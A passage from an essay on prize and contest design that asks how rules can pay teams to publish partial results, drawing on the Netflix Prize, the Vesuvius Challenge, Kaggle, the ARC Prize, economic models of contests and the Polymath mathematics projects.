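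To collect a Progress Prize, a team had to give Netflix its code and describe its method in enough detail for another specialist to reproduce the results. It also had to explain how it had improved on any earlier winners. Netflix would then publish the description but not the code, so the winners kept some of their practical advantage. They could still compete for later prizes, including the $1 million.

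A team could keep its method secret by not claiming the $50,000 Progress Prize. A team that cared only about money should have done this if it thought publishing would lower its chance of winning the $1 million main prize by more than five percentage points.

Three researchers at AT&T Labs won the first Netflix Progress Prize in 2007 and published their method. As industrial scientists, they had professional reasons to publish anyway, and the four leading teams had already presented their techniques at a conference that August. The AT&T researchers seem to have kept their lead after publishing, since they won again in 2008, together with two Austrian researchers.

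The AT&T team's error was 8.43 percent below Netflix's when it won the first Progress Prize, and the joint team's was 9.44 percent below when it won the second. By the end of the contest, in July 2009, the error was 10.06 percent below. Progress was much slower after the first publication than before it, but publication may still have helped. In *The Million Dollar Programming Prize*, Bell, Bennett and colleagues (2009) found that each improvement was harder than the last, presumably because they had already used most of the clues in the data. Nobody ran the same contest without Progress Prizes, so nobody knows how much longer the last 1.6 points would have taken without them.

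The rule also stopped working near the end. After the second Progress Prize, another 1 percent reduction in the error was enough to win the $1 million, so there could be no third Progress Prize. Netflix therefore had no way to pay for disclosure during the last months, when the leaders had the most to gain from secrecy. A sponsor can avoid this by requiring smaller improvements for each progress prize as the contest nears its goal.

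### How the Netflix teams merged

In the first year, the AT&T team also held back its best entry, which Bell and colleagues recall "saving for a rainy day." Less than two days before the deadline, the teams in fifth and sixth place merged and jumped to second, so the AT&T team submitted the saved entry. Before the score appeared, its two remaining serious rivals also merged and tied with it. The newly merged team had submitted 72 seconds earlier and would have won on a tie. The AT&T researchers turned down several offers to merge, improved their predictions slightly on the last day and won by 8.43 percent to 8.38.

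They later changed their minds about merging. Robert Bell told Marketplace (2009) that their progress had slowed in the second year and that they needed people with different ideas. The team that won the $1 million had seven members from three earlier teams, and some of them met for the first time around the day of the award.

When the seven-member team, itself a merger, passed the 10 percent mark in June 2009, the rules gave everyone else 30 days to beat it. Other leading teams used that time to merge into The Ensemble, which had about 30 members. The two teams tied, and the seven-member team won because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

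Merging was useful because an average of several different predictions is often better than any one of them. The AT&T team's winning entry in 2007 combined 107 sets of predictions. White quotes one of its members, Chris Volinsky, who told the *New York Times* that blending "only works well if you combine models that approach the problem differently". If Netflix had made every team publish its code every day, the teams might have copied one another and had less to gain by merging.

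When teams merge, they see each other's work and agree on how to divide the money, but everyone else learns nothing unless the rules require publication. The merged team is also stronger than any of the original teams, and the theory of step payments suggests that a stronger team needs a larger payment before it will publish an early result.

Mathematicians can combine results that fit together, though they can't average two proofs. In the parcel problem, one team might reduce the claim to a conjecture about networks while another is close to proving that conjecture. They could finish the problem together if they knew about each other's work. A sponsor could help by keeping a public list of who has settled what, while methods stay private.

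### The Vesuvius Challenge

The eruption of Mount Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls in Herculaneum into lumps of carbon. People who tried to unroll the scrolls mostly destroyed them. In March 2023, the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the computer scientist Brent Seales released detailed X-ray scans of some scrolls. They offered $700,000 to the first team to read four passages of 140 characters each by the end of the year. Another $300,000 would reward milestones along the way, according to To Vima's *The World’s Smartest Young Minds Just Cracked a 2000 Year Old Mystery*.

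To read a scroll this way, someone has to trace the crumpled layers of papyrus through the scan, flatten them on a computer and then find the ink, which looks almost the same as the burnt papyrus. Sean Johnson, a contestant, said in Understanding AI's *A volcano scorched hundreds of Roman scrolls* that there were "100 steps, and each one of them is its own subfield". In this respect the project was more like an open research problem than the TopCoder task was.

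In its account of the first year, Vesuvius Challenge (2024) explains that a single large prize would have led to hoarding. The organisers therefore offered progress prizes about every two months, often of $1,000 to $10,000. To collect one, winners had to release their code or research as open source.

Later winners depended heavily on this shared work.

| Contribution | How the organisers paid for it | What it made possible |
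|---|---|---|
| Flattened images of the papyrus surface | Wages for a small team | Casey Handmer noticed a "crackle" pattern in the shape of letters |
| The crackle pattern | A prize for the first ink | Luke Farritor trained a model on it and read the first word |
| Programs for finding ink on loose fragments | A $100,000 contest on the platform Kaggle | Youssef Nader adapted them to a sealed scroll |
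| Better software for tracing the layers | Three progress prizes for Julian Schilliger | The hired team mapped the areas that contestants read |

Farritor, Nader and Schilliger then formed a team and won the $700,000, submitting 15 columns of text when only four passages were required. The smaller prizes had already shown them one another's skills. The essay *Metascience of the Vesuvius Challenge* points out that Farritor also used his winnings from the first letters to buy the computers on which he trained the prize-winning model. A larger final prize could not have paid for those computers, because he couldn't have spent the money before winning it.

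The organisers hired three people full-time to trace the layers instead of offering a prize for it, and released the results to everyone. Nobody could judge the quality of a tracing before the ink was visible, and paying by area would have rewarded careless work. The job was also tedious and took a long time to learn, so people wanted a guaranteed income. The sponsor of the parcel prize might likewise hire people to run a long computer search of small cases, since everyone could use the results but few people would do the work for a chance at a prize.

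It's hard to say how much of the success was due to the open-source condition. The organisers had put the chance of anyone winning in the first year at less than 30 percent, and they say many things had to come together, including two decades of earlier work by Seales's laboratory, which ordinary research funding had supported. But the crackle pattern is a good example of what the condition was for, since Handmer found it and somebody else used it to read a word within a few months.

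### The Vesuvius Challenge in 2026

In June 2026 the organisers announced that they had unwrapped and read a complete scroll for the first time. People still had to guide the process by hand, so the new grand prize rewards automation. Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027* offers $1 million in total to teams that make another whole scroll readable with at most eight hours of human input.

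The organisers still pay for disclosure separately, and more often than before. They guarantee $20,000 every month for the best open-source contribution and add smaller awards for others. In July they reviewed 58 submissions and paid 13 contributors, according to Vesuvius Challenge's *$33.5K awarded in July*. Vesuvius Challenge's list of winners lists 33 awards for October, 15 of them for $250. Many of the $250 awards were for fixing bugs or making a tool run on another type of computer, which is useful work but would never win a grand prize.

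The rules for larger milestones are different. Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Prizes* offers $50,000 for finding the first letters in an unread scroll, but tells the finder to keep the discovery private until the official announcement. The winner doesn't have to release the code until accepting the prize. The contest therefore encourages people to share tools while it is running, but requires them to keep what they discover with those tools secret, at least temporarily. The secrecy gives experts time to check that the letters are real, but rivals may spend weeks searching a scroll in which someone has already found letters.

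Contestants still seem to share a lot. In October, Domenico Russo won $5,000 for an improved program that finds ink, and most teams trying for the first-letters prizes were soon using it. Three teams won those prizes in November.

### How often to require disclosure and what to pay

TopCoder published code immediately, Netflix published methods once a year, and the Vesuvius Challenge now makes awards every month. Frequent disclosure gives away only a small lead each time, so a small payment may be enough, whereas yearly disclosure may require the winner to give up a year's lead at once. But someone has to write up and judge every release, and a theorist may have nothing worth publishing for months. A mathematics prize would therefore do better to require publication with each claim for money than on a fixed schedule. For example, the sponsor could require the full proof of the 5n bound within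 two weeks of the claim.

The payment still has to make up for the lead a team gives up by publishing. Taking the money from the final prize weakens the motive for secrecy, as in the models of step payments, but it may also discourage people from competing, as smaller prizes may have done on TopCoder. A sponsor with extra money could add step payments without reducing the final prize, as Netflix did.

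A voluntary condition has an advantage over an automatic rule, because a team that values its lead highly can turn down the payment and stay in the contest. If strong teams keep turning it down, the sponsor learns that the payment is too low. Under an automatic rule, those teams might never enter, and the sponsor would not know why.

### Paying for reuse

The TopCoder contestants had no financial reason to hide whose code they had used, because naming someone did not reduce their own prize. They had no financial reason to be accurate either, and could have given a friend too much credit without losing any money. If the prizes were larger, a sponsor would want judges to check such statements against the work.

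The Vesuvius Challenge instead looks for signs that people use a contribution, such as questions, bug reports and feature requests. This works well for software, which people start using within days, but a lemma may not be used for years. The awards can also be small compared with what the contributions make possible. Russo's $5,000 was a tenth of what a single team could win for finding letters with his program.

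A sponsor could promise in advance that whenever it pays for a milestone, it will add 10 percent for the people whose published work the winner relied on. For the three first-letters prizes in November, this would have come to $15,000. The money should come from a separate fund, so that winners don't lose anything by being honest. This would be more predictable than clause 8b of the Millennium rules.

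### Keeping approaches apart for a while

On TopCoder, the mixed group tried almost as many approaches as the group under final disclosure. Its best score was higher than that group's but well below the best score under intermediate disclosure, and its median score was the highest of the three. Contestants plausibly benefit from developing their own ideas before seeing everyone else's, but a single trial is weak evidence for this.

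A period of separate work is easier to justify when nobody can tell which approach is best. The sponsor of the parcel prize could give teams six months to work alone and then have them all publish on the same day. Teams could protect their priority with dated deposits, as scientists do in the Protein Data Bank. But several teams may prove the same bound during those six months. The sponsor could reduce this duplication by announcing which bounds teams have reached without revealing the proofs. Once teams know that 5n is possible, however, they may all aim for 4n, and those with slower but more promising methods may give up.

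### Signs that the rule is failing

If a disclosure rule is discouraging effort, many people will read the published work while few add to it. On TopCoder, over 40 people under intermediate disclosure looked at other contestants' code but never submitted any of their own. Some may have been curious, and others may have realised they couldn't win. A sponsor should worry more if capable teams enter only after someone else has published a major step, because this suggests they are waiting for others to do the difficult early work. Larger payments for early steps would give them a reason to start sooner.

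A rush of strong entries just before a deadline suggests that teams are holding back results, as the AT&T researchers did. The Vesuvius Challenge discourages this by favouring early contributions, since other people have more time to use them. A mathematical prize could slightly reduce the payment for the 5n bound each month, but this might encourage teams to publish before they have checked their proofs.

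Finally, the sponsor can count the approaches people are still pursuing. If every new paper on the parcel problem uses the same measure of disorder, researchers may have found the right method or may just be copying the first one that worked. The sponsor could then offer a separate payment for the best bound that doesn't use that measure, even if it is weaker than the current record. A proof of 6n by a new method would earn nothing on a scale that pays only for bounds below the current record, although it might be a better starting point for reaching 2n.

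## Public scores and voluntary sharing on Kaggle

A contest can also publish everyone's scores while it runs and let contestants decide whether to publish their methods. Kaggle, a website that runs prediction contests for companies and researchers, works this way. People post a lot of code there that contestants can copy, even though posting it earns no prize money. But the rules give leading teams little reason to reveal their best ideas before the deadline.

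### How a Kaggle contest works

HeroX's *Optiver Realized Volatility Prediction* reproduces the rules of an older contest. The trading firm Optiver offered $100,000 for programs that predict how much the prices of hundreds of shares will swing over ten-minute periods. The ten best teams could each win $5,000 to $25,000.

Kaggle scores each program's predictions on test data whose answers contestants can't see. It splits this data into a public part, used for the leaderboard during the contest, and a private part, used to decide who wins. Contestants see the private scores only at the end. According to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, part of a handbook for contestants, the split is usually random, and some contests hold back most of the test data as well as the answers. In its contest, Optiver judged the programs on market data from the three months after contestants had finished building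 them, so nobody could have adjusted a program to fit those prices.

The private part is necessary because a team can raise its public score by luck. Optiver let each team submit five entries a day, or about 450 in three months. Suppose the public part consisted of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a team submitted 450 sets of random guesses. An average set would get 500 right, but the best would get about 547. That best entry would look like progress, but it would probably get only about half of the private questions right. The daily limit reduces this effect, and a team may choose at most two entries for final judging, which reduces its chance of getting lucky on the private part too.

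Limits like these matter more now that AI can produce entries with little effort. NVIDIA reports that three AI agents ran 850 experiments for a team that won a smaller Kaggle contest in March 2026. At five entries a day, submitting 850 entries to the leaderboard would take 170 days.

### What contestants may share

Contestants may not share code privately outside their team. They may publish it, but only on Kaggle's forum or in a public notebook, a web page with code that others can run and copy. Everyone in the contest can then use it, and the author must also allow commercial use. Contestants may use outside data only if every other contestant can get it for free.

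Two teams that want to combine their methods have to merge. Optiver allowed at most three people in a team, which ruled out anything like the 30-member merger at the end of the Netflix Prize. The merging teams' combined entries also could not exceed the number one team could have submitted by that date. After ten days, for example, two teams with 20 entries each could merge, but two teams with 30 each could not. Without this rule, friends could enter separately, test several times as many programs and then merge.

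Kaggle rewards public sharing with medals and ranks. It awards medals for forum posts and notebooks according to how many other users vote for them. Packt explains that votes from new users don't count towards forum medals, and that it takes 50 bronze medals to reach even the lowest forum rank. According to Packt's *Be grateful*, copies make a notebook more visible but may not contribute directly to medals. A clear introduction for beginners could get hundreds of votes, while a trick that only ten teams are good enough to use might get ten, so the medals reward popularity more than usefulness to the leading teams.

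The winners of the Optiver contest had to give the firm their code, with enough documentation to reproduce the winning entry, and a licence to use it. They did not have to share the code with the other contestants.

### Why the best methods stay private until the deadline

In the Optiver contest, third place pays $15,000 and fifth place pays $5,000. If the team in third publishes its best trick before the deadline and two teams overtake it, it loses $10,000, and the votes and reputation it earns would have to be worth that much to make up for the loss. After the deadline the ranking can't change, so the team can publish the same trick without losing prize money and still get the votes.

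Contestants who don't expect a prize have nothing to lose by sharing early. Even a leading team can publish a chart of the data or a simple working program without giving its strongest rivals much help, because they could easily make their own. Kaggle's rules should therefore produce plenty of early help for weaker contestants and leave the most valuable methods private. Clause 8b of the Millennium rules has a similar weakness, since it appeals most to people who don't expect to solve the problem.

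A score is harder to hide. A team can keep a strong program off the leaderboard, as the AT&T researchers did in the Netflix Prize, but then the team doesn't find out how well the program does on the test data.

### What a rival's score reveals

When a rival makes progress, trailing teams learn that progress is possible, but also that someone else is closer to the prize.

Suppose two equal teams are competing for a prize that requires two equally hard steps, and nobody knows whether the first step is possible. If it is, so is the second. Team B thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the first step is possible and assumes that Team A is no further along, so it puts its chance of winning at 40 percent. Then the leaderboard shows that A has taken the first step. B now knows that the step is possible, but it has two steps left and A has only one. If solving times follow the exponential distribution,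 as in the models of step payments, B's chance of winning has fallen from 40 percent to 25 percent.

Now suppose B has failed for months and thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the first step is possible. B puts its chance of winning at 10 percent, and the same news raises this to 25 percent. With these numbers, the leaderboard encourages B only if B had thought the step was probably impossible.

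If A also had to publish its method, B would catch up immediately and have a 50 percent chance of winning, which is higher than before in both cases. Seeing a rival's score discourages competitors partly because the rival's method stays hidden.

Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019) study this kind of contest in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, where contestants learn whether a project is feasible from their own efforts and their competitors' progress. They find that what the sponsor announces, and when, has a large effect on the chance of success and the time it takes. They also show that a sponsor can use intermediate awards to spread news about the competition. For example, when the sponsor pays an award for the 5n bound in the parcel problem, everyone learns that the bound is provable.

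The example of Teams A and B suggests that the sponsor could say nothing for the first few months, while most teams are hopeful anyway, and announce who has earned the award when the others may be about to give up. But if teams expect an announcement on a fixed date, such as 1 June, and the sponsor has no award to announce, they learn that none of their rivals has earned it either, and more of them may quit.

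### When to hide a success and share the prize

*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) studies problems that have only one step and may be impossible. The longer teams fail, the less likely it seems that a solution exists, until they decide it isn't worth continuing.

The standard contest is winner-takes-all, and the sponsor announces any success at once. Halac and colleagues prove that a sponsor who wants to maximise innovation can't do better by changing only one of these features, but can sometimes do better by changing both. Columbia Business School describes an alternative in which nobody learns whether anyone else has succeeded until the deadline, and everyone who has a solution by then gets an equal share of the prize.

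An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Two teams compete for $100,000 over two rounds, and each round of work costs a team $10,200. There is an even chance that the problem has a solution. If it does, a team has a one-half chance of finding it in each round it works. Both teams work in the first round under all four combinations of rules. The combinations differ in how much a team can expect to earn from a second round if it failed in the first and has heard of no success.

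| Rules | Value of a second round | Chance that somebody solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all, success announced at once | At most $10,000 | 37.5 percent |
| Equal sharing, success announced at once | At most $10,000 | 37.5 percent |
| Winner-takes-all, success hidden | At most $8,333 | 37.5 percent |
| Equal sharing, success hidden | At least $10,417 | 46.9 percent |

If the sponsor announces success at once and announces nothing after the first round, each team knows that both have failed. The chance that a solution exists falls from one-half to one-fifth. Even if its rival stops, a team that continues can expect to win only 1/5 × 1/2 × $100,000 = $10,000, which is less than the cost, so both teams quit.

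If the sponsor hides success, a team that fails in the first round knows only its own result and puts the chance that a solution exists at one-third. Under equal sharing, a team that succeeds in the second round still gets half the prize if its rival has also succeeded. If a solution exists, a rival that works in both rounds has a three-quarters chance of finding it, so a successful team's expected payment is 1/4 × $100,000 + 3/4 × $50,000 = $62,500. The second round is then worth 1/3 × 1/2 × $62,500, or about $10,417, and both teams continue. Under winner-takes-all, hiding success doesn't help, because a team that succeeds in the second round may find that its rival has already won the whole prize.

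The sponsor may badly want that second round. In their general model, Halac and colleagues show that work is worthwhile for society as long as nobody has succeeded and

*p* × *λ* × *v* ≥ *c*,

where *p* is the current chance that success is possible, *λ* is the rate at which a working team succeeds if it is, *v* is the value of a solution and *c* is the cost of the work. A team cares about the prize it might win instead of *v*, so it may stop too soon. In the example, if a solution is worth $1 million to the sponsor, two more attempts after two failures are worth $150,000 on average and cost the teams only $20,400.

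Secrecy also wastes effort, because in a quarter of all cases one team solves the problem in the first round and the other spends the second round looking for a solution that already exists. It helps only when teams doubt that the problem is solvable. If they were certain it was, a second round in the standard contest would be worth $37,500 to each team even if both continued, so secrecy would be unnecessary. Halac and colleagues find that in a broad class of contests the best rule is to share the prize and announce success once a certain number of teams have succeeded. Hiding every success until the deadline is best under some simple conditions.

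For a sponsor of step prizes, the biggest problem with hidden equal sharing is that nobody else can build on a hidden solution. This doesn't matter in a model with one step. But if the sponsor hid a proof of the 5n bound until a deadline a year away, nobody else could use it to reach 4n until then. Hidden equal sharing is better suited to the last step of a problem, or to a separate question that no later work depends on.

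### The effect of leaderboards on Kaggle

We can't tell from theory alone whether a leaderboard discourages more people than it encourages. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2021) used Kaggle's records to estimate a model of how contestants decide whether to keep submitting entries or quit. They then used the model to predict what would have happened without a leaderboard. They also ran an experiment comparing contests with and without one. On average, the leaderboard led to more entries and a better top score.

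The predictions are reliable only if the model describes contestants' decisions correctly. The experiment doesn't rely on the model, so its agreement with the predictions is reassuring. The TopCoder experiment provides no further evidence on the effect of public scores, because contestants could see one another's scores even in the group whose code stayed secret.

These results come from tasks on which nearly everyone can make some progress. A contestant who is behind can see that a better score is possible, try a small change and learn the same day whether it worked. On an open research problem, a team that learns a rival has proved a difficult bound may have no similar small change to try.

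### How the ARC Prize pays for explanations

The ARC Prize is a yearly contest on Kaggle that pays for explanations and open code as well as scores. In its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a program is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which began in 2026, consists of simple video games without instructions. The organisers run the programs without internet access, so contestants can't use the leading commercial AI models.

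The rules for 2026 offered $2 million. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* and ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* set out the details.

| Purpose | Prizes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | $275,000 for the top eight on ARC-AGI-2; $150,000 for reaching 85 percent on it; $75,000 for the top five on ARC-AGI-3; $700,000 for a perfect score on it | $1,200,000 |
| Explanations | $275,000 for the best write-up of an ARC-AGI-2 solution; $450,000 for papers | $725,000 |
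| Open code during the contest | Two rounds of $37,500 for ARC-AGI-3 | $75,000 |

An earlier draft of ARC Prize's rules offered $425,000 for the best ARC-AGI-2 score and $50,000 for the second best. The final rules cut the first prize to $75,000, kept the second at $50,000, and moved most of the difference into the write-up prize and the lower places. This makes sharing less risky, because a leading team that published a trick and fell to second place would lose $25,000 instead of $375,000.

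Judges score each paper from 0 to 5 on six criteria, including how new the method is, how well the author explains why it works, and how much the paper raises anyone's chance of reaching 85 percent. The entry's accuracy is only one of the six. Most of the prize money for papers is for those that average above 4.5, so a paper with full marks on the other five criteria needs only a little more than 2 for accuracy.

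Since 2025, ARC Prize has also required teams to publish their code before they learn their final scores. A team that saw its score first might keep its method private if it hadn't won anything. Under this rule, the organisers also get methods from teams that narrowly missed a prize.

### Who built on the shared work

In the 2025 ARC Prize, the best paper won $50,000, twice as much as the best score. The paper, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, described a very small neural network that solved about 8 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to ARC Prize (2025). A prize for scores alone would have paid little for her work, but the winning team, NVARC, used components based on her network in its system, which scored 24 percent. Contestants could not share code privately, so her method must have been public before the deadline.

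NVARC also used an improved version of the method that another team, the ARChitects, had won with in 2024. The ARChitects came second in 2025 with a new system, so sharing their method helped the field but also helped a rival beat them. NVARC's code then became a starting point for others. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a 2026 entry that combined NVARC's code with a program that uses no neural networks and scored 31.53 percent on the Kaggle leaderboard.

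All of this code moved from one year's contest to the next, or came from a paper. By contrast, the two milestone prizes of 2026 paid teams to release code during the contest. ARC Prize (2026) gave $25,000 to the company Tufa Labs for the best open solution by 30 June, and encouraged other contestants to copy it. Tufa Labs reported that its hand-built tools had made the AI model play worse, and that the model did better when it improvised. Rivals could not have learned this from a leaderboard. The third-placed contestant also had his best run with all of his program's extra machinery switched off.

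Tufa Labs published and still won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in November, but it may have been the strongest team anyway, as the AT&T researchers perhaps were after their first Progress Prize. A team that cared only about the $40,000 first prize should have accepted $25,000 to publish unless publishing lowered its chance of winning by more than 62.5 percentage points. But a team with a real hope of the $700,000 for a perfect score should have refused if publishing lowered its chance of that prize by more than about 3.6 points.

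### The results of 2026

The organisers announced the results on 4 December. Four teams passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Tufa Labs scored 72.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so nobody won the $700,000. Contestants submitted 708 papers, up from 90 the year before.

The prizes for explanations probably contributed to the increase in papers, though the number of teams also rose from 1,455 to 8,466 between the two contests. The effect of open code on the scores is harder to judge, because the AI models that contestants could download had also improved. Tufa Labs cited better models as one reason for its progress in June. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an entry that reached 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and attributes its performance to many design and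 training choices. The paper is dated 4 December, a month after the contest closed.

Paying for explanations also spread the money less widely than the rules might suggest. Chen won about $450,000 of the nearly $1 million that the organisers awarded, for both scores and writing. Although the rules promised the $150,000 bonus to the first solution to reach 85 percent, Faisal reports that all four teams shared it. ARC Prize reserves the right to give more or fewer awards than it announced. Sharing the bonus may have been fairer, but a team that had used the rules to calculate what it would lose by helping a rival would have miscalculated.

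### Problems without an automatic score

The sponsor of the parcel prize could keep a leaderboard of proved bounds, and formal verification could confirm each entry without revealing the proof to rivals. But a team that had reduced the problem to a conjecture about networks would have no score, however useful its work. The leaderboard might draw people toward small improvements in the bound and away from work that earns no score.

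A proof doesn't need a private test, because its correctness can't be a matter of luck. A limit on entries would still save the judges time if people had to read the entries.

In a prize for an open research problem, Kaggle's ban on private sharing would do more harm than good. On Kaggle, the ban stops people from entering as several teams and secretly pooling their results. But researchers often test a half-formed idea on two or three colleagues, and the ban would force them to tell either everyone or nobody. Votes would also be less useful than on Kaggle, because only a few specialists may be able to tell whether a lemma is important.

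The ARC Prize's way of judging papers would be easier to adopt. Judges could ask how new a measure of disorder is and how much it raises other people's chances of proving the 2n claim. But every ARC paper must come with a working program, which gives the judges some evidence that the method does what its author says. A sponsor of theoretical work could ask for similar evidence, such as a proof of at least one bound, even a weak one, using the new measure.

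The sponsor could also refuse to judge any work until its author has published it. Everyone could then use the losing entries as well as the winning ones. But a team that expected to lose might not enter, and might save its method for the following year.

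## Sharing partial results without a prize: the Polymath projects

In the Polymath projects, mathematicians post unfinished ideas on public blogs as they have them, for no money and often without their names on the final paper. By contrast, Kaggle contestants who expect to win usually keep their best ideas secret until the deadline. The Polymath discussions stay online, so researchers can count each participant's contributions.

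### The rules

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, proposed the first Polymath project on his blog on 27 January 2009. He asked whether many people, each contributing a little, could solve a hard problem together in the open. Barany (2010), in *But this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, describes the original ground rules. Under one rule, participants were not to write anything that required them "to go away and do some calculations on a piece of paper". Gowers wanted everyone to see how the others were thinking. Barany found that participants treated the rule as a guiding principle and did not follow it strictly.

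The polymath blog's *General polymath rules*, which followed the first project, are more relaxed. Participants may work on something alone for a long time, but they should tell the others and report what happens, even if they fail. The ideal comment is a "quantum of progress", one new insight that other people can absorb quickly. The insight can be negative, such as the reason an approach fails. In the parcel problem, the row of nine parcels that defeats one strategy would be a good comment, although it would be hard to decide how much prize money it should earn as a step.

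Each Polymath project has one thread for the mathematics, another for people following casually, and a wiki for settled results. If the project succeeds, the participants write a joint paper and publish it under a pseudonym. The stated reason is that nobody can objectively assess how much each person contributed. A sponsor who wants to divide a prize among them would still have to make that assessment.

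### The first project

Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about noughts and crosses in many dimensions. The usual three-by-three grid becomes a cube in three dimensions, and it can be extended to any higher number. The theorem implies that if you mark any fixed share of the cells, even 1 percent, three of the marked cells must form a line once there are enough dimensions. The same is true of longer lines in larger grids. Mathematicians already had a proof, but it used difficult methods from another field. Gowers wanted an elementary proof of the three-in-a-row case, or an explanation of why his suggested approach couldn't give one.

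The discussion opened on 1 February, and on 10 March he announced that the problem was probably solved. The participants had proved the whole theorem by a different route from the one he had suggested. Writing up the proof took about six months. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, published it in 2012 under the name D.H.J. Polymath, whose initials come from the theorem.

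About 39 people contributed. Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, counted more than 1,000 mathematical comments in seven weeks, and 23 people whose contributions were notable enough for the project's timeline. These are large numbers for a mathematical collaboration, but Gowers had hoped for dozens of regular contributors. Instead, he said, "the number settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

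Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The Polymath Project*, found that a small percentage of participants wrote most of the content, but that almost everyone contributed something highly influential. Later projects were similarly uneven. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021) attributes 80 percent of the work to a very active elite. A sponsor who paid only the most active people would therefore leave many useful contributions unrewarded, but paying for every comment would mostly reward volume.

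It is also hard to tell which comments matter. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues asked applied mathematics graduate students to pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The students did only about as well as a computer model. The comments themselves also helped the model more than other people's reactions to them did, which is a reason not to award money by popularity. The polymath blog tried letting readers rate comments as "useful" or "needs work", but Tao noticed that people also used the ratings to show which comments they liked or disliked.

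### Small gaps between primes

Polymath8, which began in 2013, had an unusually clear measure of progress. That May, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are at most 70 million apart. The twin prime conjecture is that the same is true with 2 in place of 70 million. Before Zhang, nobody had proved this for any fixed number.

Zhang's proof uses patterns of numbers. The pattern (0, 2, 6), for example, fits the primes 11, 13 and 17. The pattern (0, 2, 4) is unusable because, wherever you place it on the number line, one of the three numbers it lands on is divisible by 3. Zhang showed that any usable pattern with at least 3.5 million entries lands on two or more primes at infinitely many positions. Those primes can't be further apart than the width of the pattern, and Zhang had a pattern less than 70 million wide. Others could lower his bound by finding a narrower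 pattern or by proving that fewer entries were enough.

| Result | Entries needed | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, May 2013 | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| Scott Morrison's blog post, 30 May 2013 | 3,500,000 | 59,470,640 |
| Polymath8, end of June 2013 | Under 1,000 | Under 7,000 |
| Polymath8, end of the first phase | 632 | 4,680 |
| James Maynard, autumn 2013 | 105 | 600 |
| Polymath8 with Maynard, 2014 | 50 | 246 |

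The last line means that however far you go along the number line, you will always find two more primes at most 246 apart.

People were already posting small improvements in the comments under Morrison's post, so they agreed to turn the effort into a Polymath project. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) describes how Tao kept meaning to return to his own research, which he expected to take months or years. But ten minutes' work on prime gaps could give him the world record, if only briefly.

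By mid-June there were five groups, which Tao compares to a factory production line. Three improved different parts of Zhang's argument. A fourth used their results to work out how many entries a pattern needed, and the fifth looked for the narrowest pattern of that size. For several weeks the bound fell almost daily. The finished paper was 163 pages long, but nobody had needed to absorb all of it during the work.

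The project also led people to share results they might never have published. Philippe Michel and three colleagues had a better way to handle one of Zhang's estimates. Michel says that without Polymath8 they would never have dared to make such a technical improvement public, and would probably have forgotten about it. According to Boyer, researchers would publish half-steps like this if they had somewhere to put them.

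Maynard stayed out of the first phase of Polymath8 to avoid competing with it, though he read some of the posts while studying Zhang's proof. He returned to an old idea of his own and found a simpler method that gave a bound of 600 without the hardest part of Zhang's argument, which the project had spent months refining. Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions. Maynard and the project published separately and then worked together to reach 246.

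A large group was therefore very good at improving a known method, but someone working mostly alone found a better one. This is only one case, and Tao's near-discovery suggests that the group might have found the better method anyway. But it is a reason for a sponsor to keep some money for people who don't join the main effort.

The second phase also included several weeks of progress that a sponsor paying only for smaller bounds would not have rewarded. Under an unproved conjecture about how primes are distributed, Maynard had lowered the bound to 12. To lower it to 8, the participants needed a number that measured the efficiency of their method to exceed 2. Over those weeks they raised this number from 1.845 to 1.937 and then 1.951, without lowering the bound. A new trick then raised the number to 2.018, but using the trick required assuming a stronger conjecture.

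### The Erdős discrepancy problem

Polymath5 worked on a problem for which Erdős had offered $500. The problem concerns endless lists in which every entry is +1 or −1. You choose a spacing, such as every third entry, and add up the entries at that spacing until you decide to stop. Erdős conjectured that for every list, you can choose the spacing and the stopping point so that the total is as far from zero as you like. If the list alternates between +1 and −1, for example, adding every entry never takes the total past 1. But every second entry is −1, so adding just these takes the total as far below zero as you like.

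Several dozen people took part, mostly in 2010. They did not find a proof, and the project fizzled out in 2012, according to Scientific American's *Math Whiz Solves a Master's Riddle*. But they had shown that it was enough to study multiplicative sequences, in which the 15th entry, for instance, is the 3rd multiplied by the 5th. The reduced problem allows complex numbers of size 1 as entries and involves an average over randomly chosen sequences. Tao discovered this reduction during the project, as *Erdős and Arithmetic Progressions* (2015) explains.

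In September 2015 Uwe Stroinski, a mathematics instructor in Germany, suggested on Tao's blog that a problem Tao was working on might be related to the Erdős discrepancy problem. Tao thought at first that the connection was superficial, but he submitted a full proof less than two weeks later. *The Erdős discrepancy problem* (Tao, 2015) combines the Polymath5 reduction with a new theorem of Tao's and a second argument from Polymath5. Tao is the only author, but he credits Polymath5 in the abstract for the reduction and the second argument, and thanks Stroinski in the acknowledgements for suggesting the connection.

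So a stalled project produced results that someone later needed. Tao would have known about his own reduction even if he had never posted it, so Stroinski's comment is better evidence that openness helped. Polymath7 also stalled. It concerned where the hottest and coldest points of a triangular plate end up as heat spreads through it, and a researcher later used some of its ideas, with permission, in a separate paper.

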